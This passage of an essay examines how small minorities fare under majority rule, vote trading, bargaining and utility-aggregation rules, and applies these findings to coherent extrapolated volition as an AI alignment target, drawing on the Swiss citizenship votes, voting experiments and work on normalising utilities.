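The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority rule against this tradition. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes his view that giving votes equal weight, or an equal chance of being decisive, is "a way of respecting persons". People disagree in good faith about what is right, and somebody has to decide. If the ten got their way because they were right about animals, someone would have to judge that they were right, and the ninety could fairly ask why that person's judgement should count for more than theirs.

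Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because everyone's judgement about justice is fallible and tends to favour themselves, people need a way of deciding that lets them see they are being treated as equals. An equal vote gives them this even when they lose. On this view, a minority that imposes its values on everyone else overpowers them just as a majority would, but with less justification.

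These arguments are strong reasons to choose A over B, but they are much weaker as arguments for H, and neither philosopher intends them for it. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, assumes a society whose members are mostly committed to individual rights but disagree about what those rights are. He also distinguishes the people who lose a vote from the people the vote is about. Ruth loses the vote in both cases, but A is a decision about animals, while H is a decision about Ruth herself, and Waldron thinks it makes sense to talk of tyranny in cases like H. Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority if it uses equal votes to deny others their basic standing as equals.

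Equal votes also give people outside the majority less influence when the majority always votes together. In a group of 101 people who each vote by tossing a coin, any one person has about an 8% chance of deciding the result, which happens when the other hundred split evenly. If 60 of the 101 always vote together, the other 41 can never decide the result, even though their votes count the same as everyone else's.

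Drawing one ballot from a hat would also respect equality, and every vote would have the same real chance of being decisive. A supporter of majority rule can answer that this gives an equal chance to a person who wants to torment the other ninety-nine. Majority rule gives that person no chance, so it protects ordinary people very well against small groups with terrible wishes, but it can't protect a small group against everyone else.

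### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until the mid-2000s, most Swiss municipalities let resident citizens vote on each immigrant's application for citizenship. They often voted by a show of hands at an assembly. In a few places, they read leaflets about the applicants and voted by secret ballot.

The voters could decide almost as they liked, and they treated applicants unequally. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) found that in places with secret ballots, an applicant's country of origin mattered more than any other characteristic. People from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern and western Europe, while language skills made almost no difference. Yet 88% of Swiss voters in a 2008 poll opposed discrimination by country of origin in these decisions, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and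 Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). Some of them may have told the pollster what sounded right, and others may have had a slight prejudice that they acted on only when doing so had no consequences for them.

In 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that a municipality that rejects a citizenship applicant has to give reasons, which a secret ballot can't provide. Further rulings and new cantonal laws then forced about 600 municipalities to hand the decision to their elected councils. *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2019) uses this change to compare decisions by popular vote with decisions by councils. The study followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and measured the share of eligible immigrants who became citizens each year. That share depends on how many immigrants apply as well as how many applications are approved.

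Under popular votes, about 2% of eligible immigrants became citizens each year. Switching to councils raised this by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 60%, with a margin of error from 44% to 79%. The difference grew over the next three years until the rate had more than doubled. The researchers roughly estimate that 12,000 more people became citizens over five years than would have if voters had kept the decision.

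Several checks suggest that the councils caused the initial jump. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so people couldn't have timed their applications to the change. The municipalities that switched had shown no unusual trend in the five years before. Immigrants married to Swiss citizens can apply through a separate federal process that bypasses the municipality, and their naturalisation rate didn't change. The later growth is harder to interpret, since easier approval may have encouraged more people to apply.

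The researchers think councils were kinder to applicants mainly because councillors have to justify each rejection, and a court can overturn it. Of 37 municipal secretaries who discussed possible causes in interviews, 25 said the duty to give reasons played a major role. Another possible explanation is that politicians are more tolerant than voters. The researchers had no direct measure of local politicians' views, but councils had more members from the main anti-immigration party, the Swiss People's Party, in places where more residents voted for it. The switch to councils helped applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia most. It had a large effect where the anti-immigration party was strong and almost none where it was weak, which is hard to explain if politicians were just a bit more tolerant everywhere.

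Evidence from successful appeals supports the same conclusion. Years with many successful appeals were followed by more naturalisations when councils decided, but appeals made no detectable difference when voters did. That comparison rests on only 35 municipalities. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because the switch had about as large an effect where people had voted by show of hands.

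This comes close to the test of holding numbers fixed and varying power. The immigrants were equally few before and after the switch, and they had no vote in either case. Their prospects improved because the people deciding could no longer refuse them without giving a reason. A majority still decided, but it was now a majority of councillors. The study doesn't show that elected politicians are generally kinder than voters, and the researchers quote a reminder that legislatures passed almost all of the laws that segregated the American South. The applicants also weren't a minority in values, as Ruth's is, since many of them probably wanted much the same things as their neighbours.

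### Voting to destroy someone else's money

The Swiss voters might have had practical worries about new citizens, however mistaken, but laboratory experiments can remove such reasons. In *Envy in the Ballot Box* (2026), Kajsa Hansson, Kinga Barrafrem, Lewend Mayiwar and colleagues asked people to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In one version, the chooser would get 40 either way, and the stranger would get either 40 or 50. Choosing the equal split therefore cost the stranger 10 and gained the chooser nothing.

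Some participants decided alone, and others voted in groups where the majority decided. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Envy influences the way we vote*, 56.7% of people deciding alone chose the equal split, compared with 67.9% of people voting. These figures come from a study of 1,176 people, and an earlier study of 574 Swedish students found the same pattern. Voters were also more willing to give up a little of their own money to leave a stranger with less, choosing 40 each over 41 for themselves and 50 for the stranger, but they became less willing as the cost rose. This is consistent with a majority that has a mild preference and drops it when acting on it becomes expensive.

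Voting might have this effect because people are in a group, or because the majority decides. To separate the two, the researchers added groups whose members also voted, but knew that the vote of one member, drawn at random, would decide for everyone. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that people in these groups of 49 fell midway between the people deciding alone and those under majority rule. Being in a group seems to account for part of the effect and majority rule for the rest.

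The most likely explanation is that people feel less responsible when their choice probably won't matter. In a random draw among 49 people, each person's choice has about a 2% chance of deciding the outcome. Under majority rule, a vote matters only if the other 48 are tied. If each of them independently has a 68% chance of choosing the equal split, the chance of a tie is about 0.4%. People may feel freer to cast a spiteful vote than to make a spiteful choice in the random draw, because the vote is less likely to affect the outcome.

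The rule itself probably does more than this change in people's behaviour to keep strangers from getting the full 50. When people decide alone, a modest majority choose the equal split, and about 43% of strangers get the full 50. If 49 people voted with the same preferences, and were no more envious than before, the equal split would win about 83% of the time and only 17% of strangers would get the full amount. With the preferences people showed when voting, the equal split would win more than 99% of the time.

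The researchers attribute the choice of 40 each to envy, but some participants may have just thought that equal shares were fair. Ruth's neighbours would have no such excuse for choosing H. Three of the same researchers, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022), had also looked for a broader effect in *Voting and (im)moral behavior*. They gave 1,983 people a chance to take money from a charity, either alone or by referendum, and found no evidence that voting made them behave worse.

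In an IZA discussion paper, Muehlheusser and his co-authors found that people vote for a moral transgression more often when it needs more votes to pass, partly because they share the guilt. Requiring a larger majority may therefore protect a minority less than expected. But people with a chance to exploit majority rule often don't take it. Breitmoser and Tan (2017), in *Why should majority voting be unfair?*, studied a game in which one player, picked at random, proposes how to divide some money and a majority has to accept. In theory, the proposer should keep a large share and pay only as many players as needed to win the vote. In the laboratory, proposers divided the money fairly equally, and most players seemed to care about what the others got.

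## Coalitions and minorities that hold the balance

A united majority can ignore everyone else, but many majorities are made up of groups that disagree about something. When the larger side splits, a small group may decide which part of it wins. Ruth's power under majority rule therefore depends on how the other ninety vote.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures this power. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced it in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). If groups join a coalition one at a time, the group whose arrival first gives the coalition enough votes to win is pivotal. A group's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal. A textbook chapter, Macmillan's *The Shapley–Shubik Model*, illustrates one such order with voters lined up by how high a petrol tax they want, from a taxi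 driver who wants none to a bicycle commuter who wants $100 a gallon.

Suppose a proposal needs 51 of 100 votes, and the ninety and Ruth's ten each vote as a bloc. If the ninety arrive first, they have enough votes on their own, and if they arrive second, they supply the votes that the ten lacked. The ninety are pivotal in both possible orders, so their index is 1 and that of Ruth's group is 0.

Now suppose the ninety split into two blocs of 45. No bloc has 51 votes alone, but any two have at least 55 together, so whichever joins second is pivotal. Each of the three blocs comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third. Ruth's ten now have as much power as a bloc of 45, without gaining members or changing their values. A bloc of two people facing two blocs of 49 would also have an index of one third.

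| Ruth's ten face | Index of the ten |
|---|---|
| One bloc of 90 | 0 |
| Blocs of 51 and 39 | 0 |
| Blocs of 50 and 40 | 1/6 |
| Blocs of 49 and 41 | 1/3 |
| Blocs of 45 and 45 | 1/3 |

Ruth's power falls from a third to nothing if two people move from the bloc of 41 to the bloc of 49. If only one person moves, the blocs become 50 and 40. The blocs of 10 and 40 then can't win together without the bloc of 50, so the bloc of 50 has most of the power.

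The index treats every order as equally likely and doesn't account for what the blocs want. If both blocs of 45 love wilderness, they will vote together on the forests and beat Ruth by 90 to 10, whatever her index. To get anything, she needs them to disagree about something they care about more than the forests. Suppose one bloc wants to settle other planets, the other wants everyone to stay on Earth, and the ten don't mind either way. The settlers could offer to support the compromise, C, in return for the ten votes, and they would give up very little by doing so. The other bloc could make the same offer, or a better one. But the two blocs could also reach a deal with each other, perhaps to settle half the planets, and then neither would need Ruth.

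### Losing sometimes and losing every time

Everyone who votes often enough loses sometimes. If the 101 coin-tossing voters vote on many questions, each person's vote decides the result about 8% of the time, and that person then wins. In the other 92% of votes, the other voters have already settled the result, and the person agrees with it half the time, which adds 46%. Each person is therefore on the winning side about 54% of the time and has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing ten votes in a row.

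If the same 60 people vote together on every issue, the other 41 always lose. They are a persistent minority, a group that loses to largely the same people on most issues it cares about.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller shows in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992) that having the same people in the majority on every issue changes who wins but not the total number of wins. Suppose 60% of people are in the majority on each of two issues. If views on the two issues are unrelated, 36% of people get their way on both, 48% on just one and 16% on neither. If the same people are in the majority both times, 60% get their way on both and 40% on neither. The average person gets their way on 60% of the issues in either case. With ten unrelated issues, only about one person in 10,000 would lose on all of them, compared with 40% of people if the same people were in the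 majority every time.

Members of a persistent minority may have less power, or they may just have worse luck. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters who always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters who always vote against it. As a group, the white voters decide every result. But no individual, white or black, could change a result by voting differently, so all the voters have the same zero chance of casting a decisive vote.

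The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that this overlooks the power of numbers, the power people get from being among others who will act with them. Ingham and Kolodny reply with an example: Jones prays for rain only when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather, because it would have rained anyway. A white voter's vote likewise matches the result without affecting it.

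Ingham and Kolodny also describe a usual loser who is more powerful than a usual winner. In a group of five, one woman loses by four votes to one four times out of five. The remaining time, two of the others join her and she wins by three to two, so her vote decides the result. The two who never join her win four times out of five, but neither of their votes ever decides the result. So you can't tell whether a person has power from how often they win. The case of the united ninety is different, because none of them ever joins the ten, so the ten's votes never decide the result.

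### Phillips County

In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk, the legal scholar Lani Guinier described a real persistent minority. In the 1980s she helped bring a lawsuit over elections in Phillips County, a poor rural county in Arkansas. Black residents were 53% of the population but 44% of the voters. A candidate for county-wide office needed more than half the votes to win, and if nobody got that many, the top two met in a runoff two weeks later.

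Sam Whitfield, a black candidate, led the first round of one election with about 44% of the vote while white voters were divided. He then had to face a single white opponent in a runoff. His position in the first round was like Ruth's between two blocs, and the runoff reunited the ninety. According to Guinier, no black candidate had won a county-wide office that century.

White voters had reasons not to break away. Whitfield testified that a defeated white candidate had told him that he, Whitfield, was the best qualified person running, but that a white farmer couldn't support him publicly and stay in the county. Voting was also harder for black residents. About 40% of them had no access to a car, compared with 10% of white residents, and officials moved the polling places in the black neighbourhood about eleven times in two years. Black residents made up more than half the county but were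 losing elections, and poverty and official decisions probably helped make them a minority of voters. If so, their lack of power was partly a cause of their low numbers at the polls as well as a result. This account comes from Guinier, a lawyer whose side lost in court, although she says the judge accepted the facts and objected to her challenging majority rule itself.

Guinier's explanation, taken from Madison, is that a permanent majority doesn't have to fear that some of its members will defect and put today's losers in charge. Her remedy was cumulative voting, in which people have as many votes as there are seats and can give several to one candidate. With five seats, 44% of the voters could guarantee themselves two seats. Ruth's ten would get none of the five, because the ninety could give each of five candidates 90 votes, while the ten would have only 50 votes between them. With ten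 seats, the ten could give one candidate 100 votes and be sure of a seat.

That representative could still lose every vote by nine to one. Guinier therefore also wanted some legislatures to change their own voting rules so that minorities would sometimes win. In *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy*, the law professor Richard Briffault objected that this would invite a lot of outside interference in how legislatures work. But he agreed that majority rule loses its legitimacy if some people never have a chance to be in the majority.

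### Trading votes

Minorities can sometimes win by trading votes. Suppose Ruth's group has grown to thirty and wants to treat the worst diseases of wild animals. Another thirty people are stargazers who want cities to turn off their lights at night. Each member values their own group's project at 5 and the other group's at −1. The remaining forty people don't mind either project and don't vote. Any proposal needs 51 votes, so each project fails on its own with thirty. If the two groups combine their projects into one proposal, it passes with sixty. Each of the sixty gains 5 − 1 = 4, and the other forty lose nothing.

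Now suppose the projects take land and lighting that the forty need, so each of the forty loses 4 from each project. The figures below are gains and losses compared with doing nothing.

| Result | Each of Ruth's 30 | Each of the 30 stargazers | Each of the other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal treatment only | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Dark skies only | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| Both projects | 4 | 4 | −8 |

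The package still passes, this time by 60 to 40, and the traders do as well as before. If everyone's figures are on a common scale, the traders gain 240 in total and the forty lose 320. A vote trade can therefore get two small groups what matters most to them, but sometimes by imposing losses on others. Ruth's ten could lose in this way if two larger groups made a trade that involved spreading wildlife to other planets.

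The forty can respond by offering Ruth's thirty a better deal, in which they treat the animals but leave the lights on. Ruth's group would get 5 instead of 4, and the forty would lose 4 instead of 8, so this deal beats the package by 70 to 30. But the stargazers and the forty both prefer doing nothing to treating the animals, so they can defeat the new deal, also by 70 to 30. The original package can then pass again, which completes a cycle in which no group loses every vote.

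Whether such trades succeed depends on which issues people care about more. In Miller's example of two unrelated issues, each with a 60% majority, his formula implies that a package of both minority positions wins only if more than about 71% of the people who are winning on one issue and losing on the other care more about the one they are losing. If the same 60% win on both issues, they are a solid majority and no trade can succeed.

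### Cycles as protection

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, argued that voting cycles, in which every result can lose to some other, may help keep a democracy together. People who study voting mathematically usually treat this as a defect. Pluralists, who see politics as competition among many overlapping groups, had long thought that a society is more stable if its disagreements cut across each other. Miller pointed out that much the same patterns of disagreement produce cycles. A cycle gives losers a reason to keep taking part, since some other coalition can always overturn the latest result.

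If the majority's preferences form a cycle, anyone who ranks the options consistently from best to worst must win at least one of the votes between pairs of options. Suppose Ruth has such a ranking and loses every vote. The majority's ranking is then the reverse of hers, so it also runs consistently from best to worst, and there is no cycle.

Winning one vote may not help Ruth much. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when options differ in two or more respects, such as how much wilderness to keep and how much to spend on it, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any option to any other. The exceptions occur only when people's favourite options balance in a very particular way. The proof assumes that people vote for whichever of two options is closer to their favourite, without planning ahead. If they do, someone who controls the order of voting can steer the group almost anywhere,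 including to an option that most people hate. Further votes could undo a bad result for Ruth but could also bring it back, so her outcome depends a lot on when the voting stops.

Cycles also seem to be much less common than the theory suggests. Grofman and Uhlaner, in *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, write that researchers almost never observe them. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, also call them very rare in practice but allow that some may go unnoticed. That is plausible, because a committee that votes on a few options in a fixed order would not discover a cycle. Even so, cycles seem too rare for a minority to rely on.

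The groups that most need this protection are the least likely to have it. Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part II* argues that the "discrete and insular minorities" that American judges have thought need special protection are in trouble because the usual instability is missing. Its example is Georgia's race laws around 1930, which were very stable.

### Buying the cheapest partner

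When someone has to put a majority together, it matters who will join for the smallest share. David Baron and John Ferejohn (1989) built the standard model of this kind of bargaining. In a short version, three people have €60 to divide and two rounds in which to do it. In each round, a lottery picks one of them to propose a division, which passes if two of the three vote for it. Their chances of being picked are 36%, 33% and 31%. If both rounds fail, everyone gets nothing.

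The way to solve the model is to start at the end:

1. In the second round, the others get nothing if they vote no. The model assumes that they accept any offer, so the proposer keeps the full €60.
2. Before that round begins, the 36% member can therefore expect 0.36 × €60 = €21.60. The 33% member can expect €19.80 and the 31% member €18.60.
3. In the first round, nobody will sell their vote for less than they could expect by waiting. A proposer needs one other vote and buys the cheaper one.
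4. The 36% and 33% members both buy the 31% member for €18.60 and keep €41.40. The 31% member buys the 33% member for €19.80 and keeps €40.20. Nobody ever buys the 36% member.

The 36% member gets money only when proposing, so their expected payoff is 0.36 × €41.40, or about €14.90.

| Chance of proposing | Price of this member's vote | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | €21.60 | €14.90 |
| 33% | €19.80 | €19.80 |
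| 31% | €18.60 | €25.30 |

The weakest member should do best, because everyone wants a partner who will accept a small share. This result depends on a known last round. If the bargaining can go on indefinitely, the model predicts that a greater chance of proposing never lowers a member's payoff.

Researchers tested this at the University of Amsterdam with 198 students, who played 30 games in groups of three that changed after each game. Each member wrote a proposal, and a lottery with the chances above picked the one they voted on. Before each of the last 15 games, players could pay up to €1 for a better chance of getting the role they wanted. According to the model, they should have paid the full euro for the 31% role.

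Most of them wanted the 36% role instead, and they were usually right. In the basic version of the game, members with a greater chance of proposing didn't earn less on average. The same was true when the researchers made the second-round chances much more unequal, and when a computer cast everyone's votes. The exception was a version in which a computer gave the whole €60 to one member by lottery if the first round failed. In that version, the 33% member earned more than the 36% member (€22.33 compared with €20.20), but the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last few games. Most players who paid for a role still chose the 36% one.

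Players learned to buy only one partner, but they often bought the more expensive one. In the last five games, about 40% of those who left one person out still chose the more expensive partner in three of the versions, and more than half did in the version where the computer voted. Players with a high chance of proposing were especially likely to prefer each other. They may have liked partners in a similar position, or felt that a better chance of proposing entitled someone to a share, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

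Gantner and Oexl found a similar preference in *Respecting entitlements in legislative bargaining* (2023). Their 240 participants earned points in a quiz, and each group of three divided a sum of money that depended on its members' points. In the groups that decided by majority vote, proposers who left one person out almost always teamed up with someone who had contributed the same number of points as they had. Larger groups may also prefer partners who are more like themselves, so Ruth can't count on an invitation just because she would ask for little in return for her ten votes.

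In other groups, a lottery picked one person to decide alone. After some experience, over a third of proposers under either rule gave 10% or less to people whose consent they didn't need. Breitmoser and Tan observed fairly equal divisions, which these were not, although most proposers still gave everyone more than 10%. A small group outside the winning coalition would probably often get something, but it couldn't insist on it.

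### When one decision settles everything

Several of these protections depend on a later vote, but CEV might make a single decision about the whole future. If there were only one vote, nobody could win 54% of the time, and a majority would have no reason to fear defectors at the next election. In *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier also writes that losers can often take comfort in allies who win in other districts, but a machine that counts all of humanity together has only one district.

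Taking turns would be difficult too. Guinier asked her four-year-old son what six children should play if four wanted tag and two wanted hide and seek. He said they would play tag first and then hide and seek. Ruth and the ninety can't do this if her turn comes first, because B would end most of wild nature and might leave nothing for the ninety's turn. If the ninety went first, she would have to trust them to stop when their turn ended.

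Vote trades could still happen, since one decision can cover many questions. The stargazers and Ruth's thirty needed only one vote on one package. A machine that understood everyone's wishes might find trades that people would overlook, and neither side would have to worry about the other breaking its promise. But the machine could just as easily find the majority that left Ruth out and needed the fewest concessions, and she would have no later chance to break it up with a better offer.

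A cycle would also need a rule for ending it, and whoever wrote that rule would have much of the power that the person who sets the order of voting has in McKelvey's result. If the rule treated a cycle as a failure to agree and left things as they were, Ruth would get A.

Her position would be better if the decision only set background rules, a possibility Yudkowsky allowed for, and people kept making other choices under them. Coalitions could then shift again, provided the rules left the treatment of wild animals open. A united bloc of ninety would have little reason to leave it open, but two blocs of 45 that each feared losing to the other might want to keep as many questions open as they could.

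## Adding up how strongly people care

Small groups can gain when larger ones disagree with each other, but if the other ninety voters are united, they never need Ruth's ten votes. She might still get something if the procedure measured how much each person cares, which an ordinary ballot doesn't do.

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to take into account how strongly people care, so 10% of humanity with a strong preference might counter a muddled 60%. Under his proposed rules, a wish gains weight when more people share it, when they feel it more strongly, or when the philosophy behind it is more settled. It loses weight as more people oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. He gave no formula for combining these factors. Arbital gives an everyday example in which you can carry only one kind of juice to two thirsty people. If there is no kind they both like, you toss a coin to decide which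 of them gets a juice they like, and you choose one the other doesn't mind.

Arbital applies this to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting them, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent the harm without first seizing control of the machine.

In both cases, the few who care strongly are stopping something. Ruth wants to change the forests, so she needs a procedure that lets people who care strongly make changes as well as block them.

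### Harsanyi's theorem

The simplest such procedure is to add up everybody's utilities and choose the outcome with the largest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical basis in 1955. He made three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, using some utility number for the group.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group's ranking treats them as equally good.

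He proved that the group's utility, W, must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is its weight, and so on for all n people. If the group's ranking must also favour any change that somebody wants and nobody minds, the weights can all be positive.

Tossing a coin between two outcomes shows why. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes, and the group's utility has to be halfway too. Only a weighted sum always meets this requirement. Suppose someone instead judged outcomes by the worst-off person's utility, and had one treat, worth 1, to give to either of two people. Whoever gets it, the other person has 0, so both outcomes have a value of 0 and the toss should too. But the toss gives each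 person an expected utility of 0.5, so under this rule its value is 0.5.

Some people think this counts against the theorem. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a coin for the treat seems fairer than handing it to one of them, but the two are equally good when judged by a sum. The same assumption also rules out drawing a ballot from a hat, which would have given Ruth a 10% chance of B. A group that follows expected utility never prefers a lottery to the lottery's best possible outcome, so if A has the higher total, the group picks A for certain.

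Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If you double all of Ruth's utilities, they still describe the same preferences, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody puts her utilities and her neighbour's on a common scale.

The economist Amartya Sen also questioned whether these numbers measure how well off people are. The numbers depend partly on how cautious people are. Ruth would give up C for a 40% chance of B, but a more cautious person who cared just as much about animals might want a 50% chance, so C would count as 0.5 for that person in the sum.

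### Adding up the three futures

If we take the numbers in the running example at face value and weight everyone equally, A scores 90 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 90, B scores 10, and C scores 90 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.4 = 89.5. A wins by half a point, so Ruth gets nothing, as she did under majority rule.

This time, though, she is very close. If all ten were the cautious kind, C would win by 90.5 to 90. Doubling the utilities of the ten raises C to 93.5, while A stays at 90. C wins if each of the ten counts for between 1.125 and 14.25 times as much as one of the ninety, and B wins above that.

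More allies also help her sooner than they would in a vote:

| Size of Ruth's group, out of 100 | Majority rule picks | The largest total is |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or fewer | A | A |
| 12 to 49 | A | C |
| 51 to 61 | B | C |
| 62 or more | B | B |

Two more people would get her the compromise. But a group of 51 to 61 does worse than under majority rule, because the people it could have outvoted still count.

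If we now add the hostile option, H, with the original utilities, it scores 90 × 1.01 − 10 × 10 = −9.1. The ninety would gain 0.9 in total and the ten would lose 100, so H loses when utilities are added, though it would win any majority vote. Numbers still matter, because if the hated group were smaller than about one person in a thousand, everyone else's slight pleasure would outweigh the group's losses and H would win. Among eight billion people, that leaves a group of nearly eight million unprotected, and a majority that cared intensely, like Arbital's would-be slaveowners, could outweigh a much larger minority.

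### Putting people on one scale

When only A, B and C are on the list, the running example uses range normalisation, which sets each person's best option at 1 and their worst at 0. H falls outside that scale because it is worth −10 to each of the ten.

Suppose someone adds H to the list and rescales everyone's scores from 0 to 1 again. On Ruth's scale, H becomes 0, A rises to 0.91, C rises to 0.95, and B stays at 1. Her gain from getting C instead of A shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04, and A's overall lead over C grows from half a point to about four points. Adding an option that Ruth finds terrible therefore reduces her influence over the choice among the others.

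Rescaling also weakens her protection against H. If only one person in a hundred shared her values, A would beat H by 99 to 90 on the original numbers, but H would win by 99 to 98.93 after rescaling.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare several such methods in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020). They write mostly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory an equal say, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too.

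Their objection to range normalisation involves Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism and gives a 1% chance to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. Lying would take her from the top of the absolutist theory's scale to the bottom. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, so her family's deaths make very little difference on it. Under range normalisation, the theory she gives 1% therefore outweighs the other, and she should tell the truth. In the same way, a neighbour who thought any interference with a forest was absolutely wrong would have an advantage over Ruth, who can imagine many things much worse than A.

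Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to rescale utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, the average squared distance from their mean. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on a sum, so they measure people's say by how far their utilities are from indifference. With the ordinary notion of distance, equal say then means equal variance. They get the same answer by equalizing how much each person could expect to gain, by their own standards, from a tiny increase in their weight. Rescaling is one way to limit the influence of what philosophers call a "utility monster", someone whose extremely strong preferences would swamp everybody else's.

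With A, B and C on the list, equal variance makes each of the ten count about 1.12 times as much as one of the ninety. They need 1.125 for the compromise to win, so A still wins narrowly. If someone splits C into two versions that everybody values equally, one where people treat the animals in spring and one in autumn, each of the ten counts about 1.17 times as much and the compromise wins. Listing A twice instead would lower the figure to 1.04. So whoever writes the list can decide what happens to the forests without anyone's values changing.

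### A man with one wish

Equal variance can give a single person far more power than this. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bob, who gives the highest possible utility to exactly one option and the lowest to all the others. His influence grows with the number of options:

1. Suppose there are n options, and Bob values his favourite at 1 and the rest at 0. The mean of his utilities is 1/n, and their variance is (n − 1)/n².
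2. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is √(n − 1)/n. To give Bob a variance of 1, we divide his utilities by this number. His favourite is then worth n/√(n − 1) more to him than anything else, or about √n.
3. Take an ordinary person who values half the options at 1 and half at 0. The standard deviation is ½, so after rescaling, a good option is worth 2 more than a bad one. That is the most this person can lose.
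4. If N such people all dislike Bob's favourite, they lose at most 2N between them. Bob outvotes them if √n is greater than 2N, which means that n is greater than 4N².

Bob needs about 39,000 options to win against 99 people, and about 2.6 × 10²⁰ to win against eight billion. That second number is large, but 68 independent yes-or-no questions about the future have more possible combinations of answers. He would win even if his favourite were the worst possible outcome for everybody else.

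Cederborg points out that two similar methods have the same problem. One equalises the average distance from a person's median option, and the other equalises the average gap between pairs of options. Bob would need even fewer options, about 2N under the first method and 4N under the second.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the options differently, weighting each by a prior probability, which is how likely a decision-maker would think it before learning anything about the world. If Bob's favourite has probability p, it is worth 1/√(p(1 − p)) to him. With a probability of one in ten, that is 3.3, and two ordinary people could outvote him. But at most ten options can each have a probability that high, and a machine that could rearrange the world in detail would have vastly more than ten to choose from. Cederborg claims that Bob wins however we count the options, because a normal person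 always has many options close to the best and many close to the worst. That seems right for any method detailed enough to distinguish Bob's favourite from similar futures. A method that lumped similar futures together would limit him, but only by ignoring differences he cares about.

It is less clear that someone like Bob could exist, because he would have to think that a future with one grain of sand out of place was no better than the worst torture. Cederborg suggests that Bob might care only about which AI takes over next, so that only the exact successor he has in mind would satisfy him. Even so, I doubt that many people are like this. Someone much less extreme could still cause trouble, because influence grows gradually as a person's wishes become narrower. If you would be happy with only one future in a million and thought all the others equally bad, your favourite would be worth about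 1,000 to you, as much as 500 ordinary people could lose between them.

Narrow fears give people the same power as narrow wishes. If there were only one way to hurt Ruth, equal variance would give her a very strong objection to it. But a powerful machine could hurt her in countless ways, so her objection is spread across all of them and is much weaker against each.

Range normalisation stops Bob easily. Nothing is worth more than 1 to anybody, so two people who would each lose 1 can outvote him. But under the same method, H wins against one person in a hundred.

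### When people exaggerate

Without a machine that could work out people's volitions, a procedure has to ask people how much they care, and they can exaggerate. If Ruth's ten double the numbers they report, C wins by 93.5 to 90, even if they are exaggerating. The ninety can then double theirs too, and A wins again, by 180 to 179.

Making everyone report numbers between 0 and 1 ends this race, but people can still lie within those limits. Ruth would report 1 for C instead of 0.4. The ninety could respond by reporting 0 instead of 0.95, and C would lose by 90 to 10, as it does in a vote.

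Another remedy is to make people give something up to say that they care a lot. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005. Everyone gets the same number of votes for a series of decisions and can cast several on one decision, which leaves fewer for the rest. As Casella, Gelman and Palfrey explain in *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006), this gives people a reason to cast more votes on the decisions that matter more to them.

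Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give the example of 55 people who want to pass three proposals and 45 who want to reject them all.

| Proposal | Value of passing it to each of the 55 | Value of rejecting it to each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Under majority rule, all three pass, and no vote trade can change this, because the 55 are a solid majority. But passing the third proposal is worth only 55 in total, while rejecting it is worth 135. If everybody has three votes, the 45 can put all 135 of their votes on that proposal. The 55 have 165 votes, so they could still pass it, but they would have fewer than 30 left for the two proposals they care about more.

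Giving everyone the same budget of votes is also a way of normalising, because people who feel strongly about everything then have no more influence overall than people who feel mildly about everything.

### Testing storable votes

Casella and her co-authors tried this with 167 students in California and at Princeton. Most of them voted in groups of five, with three people permanently in the majority and two permanently in the minority. Each round had two proposals. Students had one ordinary vote on each, plus two bonus votes to use as they liked. A computer picked how much each proposal was worth to them, from 1 to 100, and they had to decide how many bonus votes to use on the first before learning the value of the second.

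The minority would have won nothing under majority rule. With storable votes, it won 22–26% of the time in sessions where everyone on the same side valued a proposal equally. When each person's value was independent, it won about 15% of the time, except in a session with groups of five against four, where it won about 23%. Minority players earned 32–44% as much from the votes as majority players when values were shared, and 16–30% as much when values were independent.

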